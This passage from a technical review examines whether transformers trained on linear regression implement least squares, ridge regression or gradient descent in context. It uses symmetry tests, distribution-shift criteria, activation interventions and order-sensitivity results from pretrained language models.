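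Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, provide similar evidence. When the weights came from an exponential distribution with mean 1, their transformer beat least squares and ridge regression on short contexts. Such weights have a mean square of 2 and a variance of 1, so with no examples, guessing the mean gives half the expected squared error of guessing zero. Cao and colleagues suggest that the network infers the weight distribution from the prompt, but a network trained on one distribution can store its mean instead. They also use "robust" in a special sense. In the experiments with unusual inputs, for instance, they trained and tested each network on the same input distribution.

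This view predicts that the network fails on unfamiliar data in the way its formula fails when the constants stay fixed.

**The network has an approximation that works only near its training data.** Supporters of this view point to failures on prompts that standard methods handle without any new constants. Naim and colleagues distinguish between having almost no error on the training distribution and determining a and b in f(x) = ax + b from the prompt. They argue that their networks do only the former, and that training on a wider range costs accuracy. A six-layer network trained on standard Gaussian coefficients had almost no error on familiar functions, but at ten times the usual standard deviation its error was 44% of that from always predicting zero. Another, trained on coefficients between −5 and 5, reduced this to 12%, but had an error of about 1% at the original scale. (The second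 network's test inputs also covered a narrower range.)

A crude rule can be more general than an accurate network. At the usual standard deviation, the 12-layer transformer was more accurate than a rule that averages the outputs of the three nearest examples. At ten times that standard deviation, the rule had a squared error of 4.0, compared with 73.5 for the transformer.

The last two positions can become impossible to separate. If all 9.5 million parameters of a network count as tuned constants, no failure could refute the second one. Its supporters therefore have to write down the formula and name its constants before the test.

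Success on new weight vectors from the training distribution does not distinguish between the three positions either, because it is consistent with all of them. *High-Dimensional Statistics*, however, treats success on a task vector absent from the training list as true in-context learning.

### Symmetries of the known algorithms

A symmetry is a change to the prompt that leaves a method's prediction the same or changes it in a known way. In the table, changes to the inputs also apply to the query, and λ, η and the preconditioning matrix stay fixed.

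| Method | Reorder examples | Rotate inputs | Multiply inputs by c | Any invertible linear change of inputs | Multiply targets by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, fully determined | Same | Same | Same | Same | Times c |
| Minimum-norm least squares, underdetermined | Same | Same | Same | Changes | Times c |
| Ridge regression | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Times c |
| Gradient descent from zero | Same | Same | Changes | Changes | Times c |
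| Preconditioned gradient descent from zero | Same | Usually changes | Changes | Changes | Times c |

These methods use the context only through the sums XᵀX = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ and Xᵀy = Σ yᵢxᵢ, which don't change when the examples are reordered.

**Linear changes.** Replace every input x by Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. XᵀX becomes A(XᵀX)Aᵀ, and Xᵀy becomes AXᵀy. The least squares weights are then

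(A XᵀX Aᵀ)⁻¹ A Xᵀy = (Aᵀ)⁻¹w,

and the prediction is (Aᵀ)⁻¹w · Ax = w·x, as before. The derivation needs the inverse of XᵀX, so it covers only fully determined problems. In an underdetermined one, A can change which perfect fit is the smallest. If the only example is (1, 1) with output 3, the minimum-norm prediction at (1, 0) is 1.5. Doubling the second coordinate turns the example into (1, 2), and the prediction falls to 0.6.

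A rotation A satisfies AAᵀ = I, so the ridge penalty λI equals A(λI)Aᵀ, and A cancels as it does in least squares. Gradient descent from zero keeps its weights a combination of the inputs, so its predictions depend on the inputs only through their inner products, which rotations preserve. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) uses a similar step-by-step argument for neural networks trained by gradient descent. If gradient descent uses a preconditioning matrix B, rotating the inputs has the same effect as replacing B with AᵀBA, which generally differs from B unless B is a multiple of the identity.

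**Scale.** Multiplying the inputs by c divides every weight vector that fits the examples exactly by c, so the smallest such vector stays the smallest and its prediction does not change. With λ and η fixed, the predictions of ridge regression and gradient descent do change, because XᵀX changes size relative to λ and η. The last column follows from the linearity in the targets described earlier.

The two-example prompt with the query (1, −1) illustrates three of these changes: reordering, rotation and a linear change that is not a rotation. The table adds a method that takes one gradient step per example, in order:

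| Method | Original | Examples swapped | Inputs rotated by 90° | Second coordinate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.27 |
| One gradient step on all examples, η = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.4 |
| One gradient step per example, η = 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.4 | −1.16 |

The last two methods give the same prediction on the original prompt but different predictions when the examples are swapped. Not every method that reads examples one at a time depends on their order. The Sherman–Morrison updates also add one example at a time, but their final result is the ridge solution whatever the order.

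### What a violation can show

An algorithm's symmetry holds on every prompt, so a single pair of prompts can rule the algorithm out. If a network gives clearly different predictions before and after a rotation, it is not implementing exact least squares, ridge regression with any penalty, or gradient descent from zero with any step size and number of steps. The test doesn't require averaging over prompts or knowing the correct answer.

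When the inputs are standard Gaussian, reordering the examples or rotating the inputs produces a prompt exactly as probable under the training distribution as the original. If the model's prediction changes, the change can't be due to unfamiliar data.

For the same reason, passing these tests is weak evidence. If a network's average squared gap from least squares is e, the average squared difference between its predictions on a prompt and on the rotated version is at most 4e, because both predictions are close to the same answer. For Garg's network at 40 examples, this bound is 0.0024 on the normalised scale. Any equally accurate network would pass on average, however it works inside. The tests are more useful for finding rare prompts where the symmetry fails badly.

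Panwar and colleagues ran such a test on a regression transformer without position encodings. They tried 20 orders of the examples at each prompt length and found that the error barely changed. They report errors rather than individual predictions, but an accurate network should produce this result.

*PEARL* (2025) reports the opposite for a GPT-2 model that it also trained from scratch on linear functions:

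| Examples | Average error | Error with the worst order | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.45 | 2.67 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 3.34 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 5.03 | 3.9 |

Every method in the symmetry table would give a ratio of 1, so this model runs none of them. But always predicting zero would score about 1 on standard tasks, so the model had barely learned the problem. The ratio also tends to grow with the number of possible orders, which rises from 6 to 120. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about accurate networks.

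Sometimes an error curve alone can prove that a network is not rotation-invariant. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) defines a rotation-invariant algorithm as one whose prediction stays the same when the training data and the test input rotate together. Such an algorithm must treat all directions alike, so on sparse tasks it can do no better than the best predictor for randomly rotated versions of those tasks. Without noise, that predictor is minimum-norm least squares, which has an error of 0.5 after ten examples in 20 dimensions. Garg's network for sparse tasks had an error of 0.09, so it cannot be rotation-invariant. It must have stored information about the coordinate axes, which fits either the second or the third position.

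### What a fair shift test needs

Tests on unfamiliar data can separate methods that agree on familiar data, but a failure is easy to misread. Four requirements reduce the risk.

**The reference algorithm should keep the constants suited to the training data.** A network trained at one noise level should be compared with ridge regression that uses the penalty for that level. If the comparison is with gradient descent, the step size should be the one that suited the network's training inputs. Retuning these constants for the test data would give the reference algorithm information that the network never received.

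**The candidates disagree on the new data.** Queries perpendicular to the whole context, for example, cannot separate the standard methods.

A failed test is evidence about the regression method only if the network can read the prompt and express the answer. Input directions the network was not trained on, unfamiliar position encodings and a limit on the size of outputs can each cause a failure unrelated to that method. A control, such as retraining only the input map, can check for this.

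The researcher states in advance how far a network's predictions may be from a candidate algorithm's and still count as a match. This tolerance should be less than half the distance between the candidates' predictions, so that a network can match only one of them. Reporting the gap between the network and the algorithm at several sizes of shift from the training distribution also helps, since any network with bounded outputs will fail on a sufficiently extreme prompt.

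Three earlier tests meet these requirements to different degrees:

| Change after training | Prediction with constants fixed | What a failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tripled (Garg) | Least squares and ridge work, but gradient descent can diverge | Gradient descent with a fixed step size |
| Inputs from an unseen subspace (Hill) | Plain methods work, but a learned preconditioner can fail | A learned preconditioner, or an untrained input map |
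| Targets ten times larger (Liu) | All methods linear in the targets keep their relative error | A linear method with a limit on its outputs |

Hill and colleagues' subspace test is therefore good evidence against the plain textbook methods, but much weaker evidence for the third position over the second.

To separate those two positions, researchers should compare the network's wrong answers with those a fixed formula predicts, because methods that share the right answer rarely make the same mistake. In the example that opened this section, returning (8, 4) on the doubled inputs is much stronger evidence that a network matches the gradient step with η = 0.2 than returning (2, 1) on the original inputs. Von Oswald's single layer comes close to this result, because its loss on wider inputs rose together with that of the fixed gradient step.

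### What internal interventions could add

A researcher can test which steps a network uses to reach its prediction by changing a quantity in the activations and checking whether the prediction changes as it would if the network used the proposed algorithm. Neither outputs nor probes can show which steps the network uses.

Suppose a network seems to store its current weight estimate after each gradient step. A researcher could test whether later layers use that estimate by changing it. In the two-example prompt, the estimate is (1.0, 0.6) after one step and (1.48, 0.88) after the next. Adding 1 to the first weight after the first step changes the estimate by (1, 0), which gradient descent would multiply by I − ηXᵀX in the next step to give (0.6, −0.2). The new estimate should therefore be (2.08, 0.68), and the prediction at the query (1, −1) should rise from 0.6 to 1.4. If the prediction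 does not change, the later layers do not use the stored estimate as gradient descent would. Newton's iteration would mainly store an approximate inverse of XᵀX, and changing that inverse should have a different effect.

Interventions could also help find the cause of a failure. If a network predicts badly on tripled inputs, a researcher could take the activations that seem to set the step size on the original prompt, adjust them for the new scale, and copy only those into the run on the tripled inputs. If accuracy returned, one badly tuned constant would explain the failure, which is consistent with the second position. If no such repair worked at any layer, the third position would become more plausible.

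These experiments are harder to interpret than the symmetry tests. The researcher has to know where and how the network encodes the quantity, and Akyürek's probes suggest that the encoding is nonlinear. A crude edit can also produce activations that never occur naturally, and the prediction may then fail for an unrelated reason. An intervention that succeeds on familiar prompts identifies the steps the network uses on those prompts, so researchers have to repeat it on prompts from a shifted distribution to test generality.

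### Evidence from pretrained language models

In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi apply the order test to language models. They call an algorithm equivalent to in-context learning if training the model on the examples with that algorithm gives the same outputs as putting the examples in the prompt, for all examples and queries. Reordering the examples must then affect both outputs in the same way. Gradient descent on the whole set of examples ignores order, so the two are not exactly equivalent if reordering the examples in even one prompt changes the model's output.

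Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on sorting news articles by topic. They put eight examples in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. The probabilities varied more for in-context learning than for gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent or Adam, although the results of the last two can also depend on order. In separate comparisons, they updated either all the parameters or the value matrix of a single layer, and neither version closely matched in-context learning. They could not search every subset of parameters, and they conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remains an open hypothesis.

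They also argue that transformers with a causal mask must be sensitive to order, since each token depends on the tokens before it. This does not follow, because the query comes last and can attend to every example, and the hand-built gradient descent layer adds up the examples' contributions, which gives the same sum in any order. Order sensitivity therefore has to be measured in each model.

Newer language models are still sensitive to the order of their examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested GPT-5 nano and models with up to 27 billion parameters, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Reordering the examples affected accuracy almost as much as replacing them all, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points across orders and 2.3 across sets. Li and colleagues did not test the largest commercial models.

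A direct regression test would address the question more closely. Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng (2026) describe one in *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. They compare its squared error on linear tasks with the errors of one gradient step and of GD++, and add sine functions as unfamiliar tasks. But they report only classification results for commercial models and none for TinyLlama, so the test is not yet evidence for any position.

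Another limitation is that the test compares errors rather than predictions. It is also unclear which constants, such as the step size, to give the references, because a language model has no known training distribution of regression tasks from which to derive them. If the model reads the numbers as text, it could also fail because it handles digits badly.

None of this settles what happens in networks trained only on regression. Shen and colleagues themselves distinguish between in-context learning that emerges from training on ordinary text and the kind that researchers train directly. Order carries meaning in text, so responding to it helps a language model make better predictions. In the regression prompts, the examples are drawn independently and every order is equally likely, so training pushes the network to ignore order.

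"Gradient descent" also means different things in the two lines of work. In Shen's comparison it updates the language model's own parameters, whereas in the regression hypothesis it updates the short weight vector w, which the network would have to estimate in its activations. A language model could therefore fail Shen's test even if a regression network runs gradient descent on w, and a regression network that passes every test would not show that language models learn the same way.
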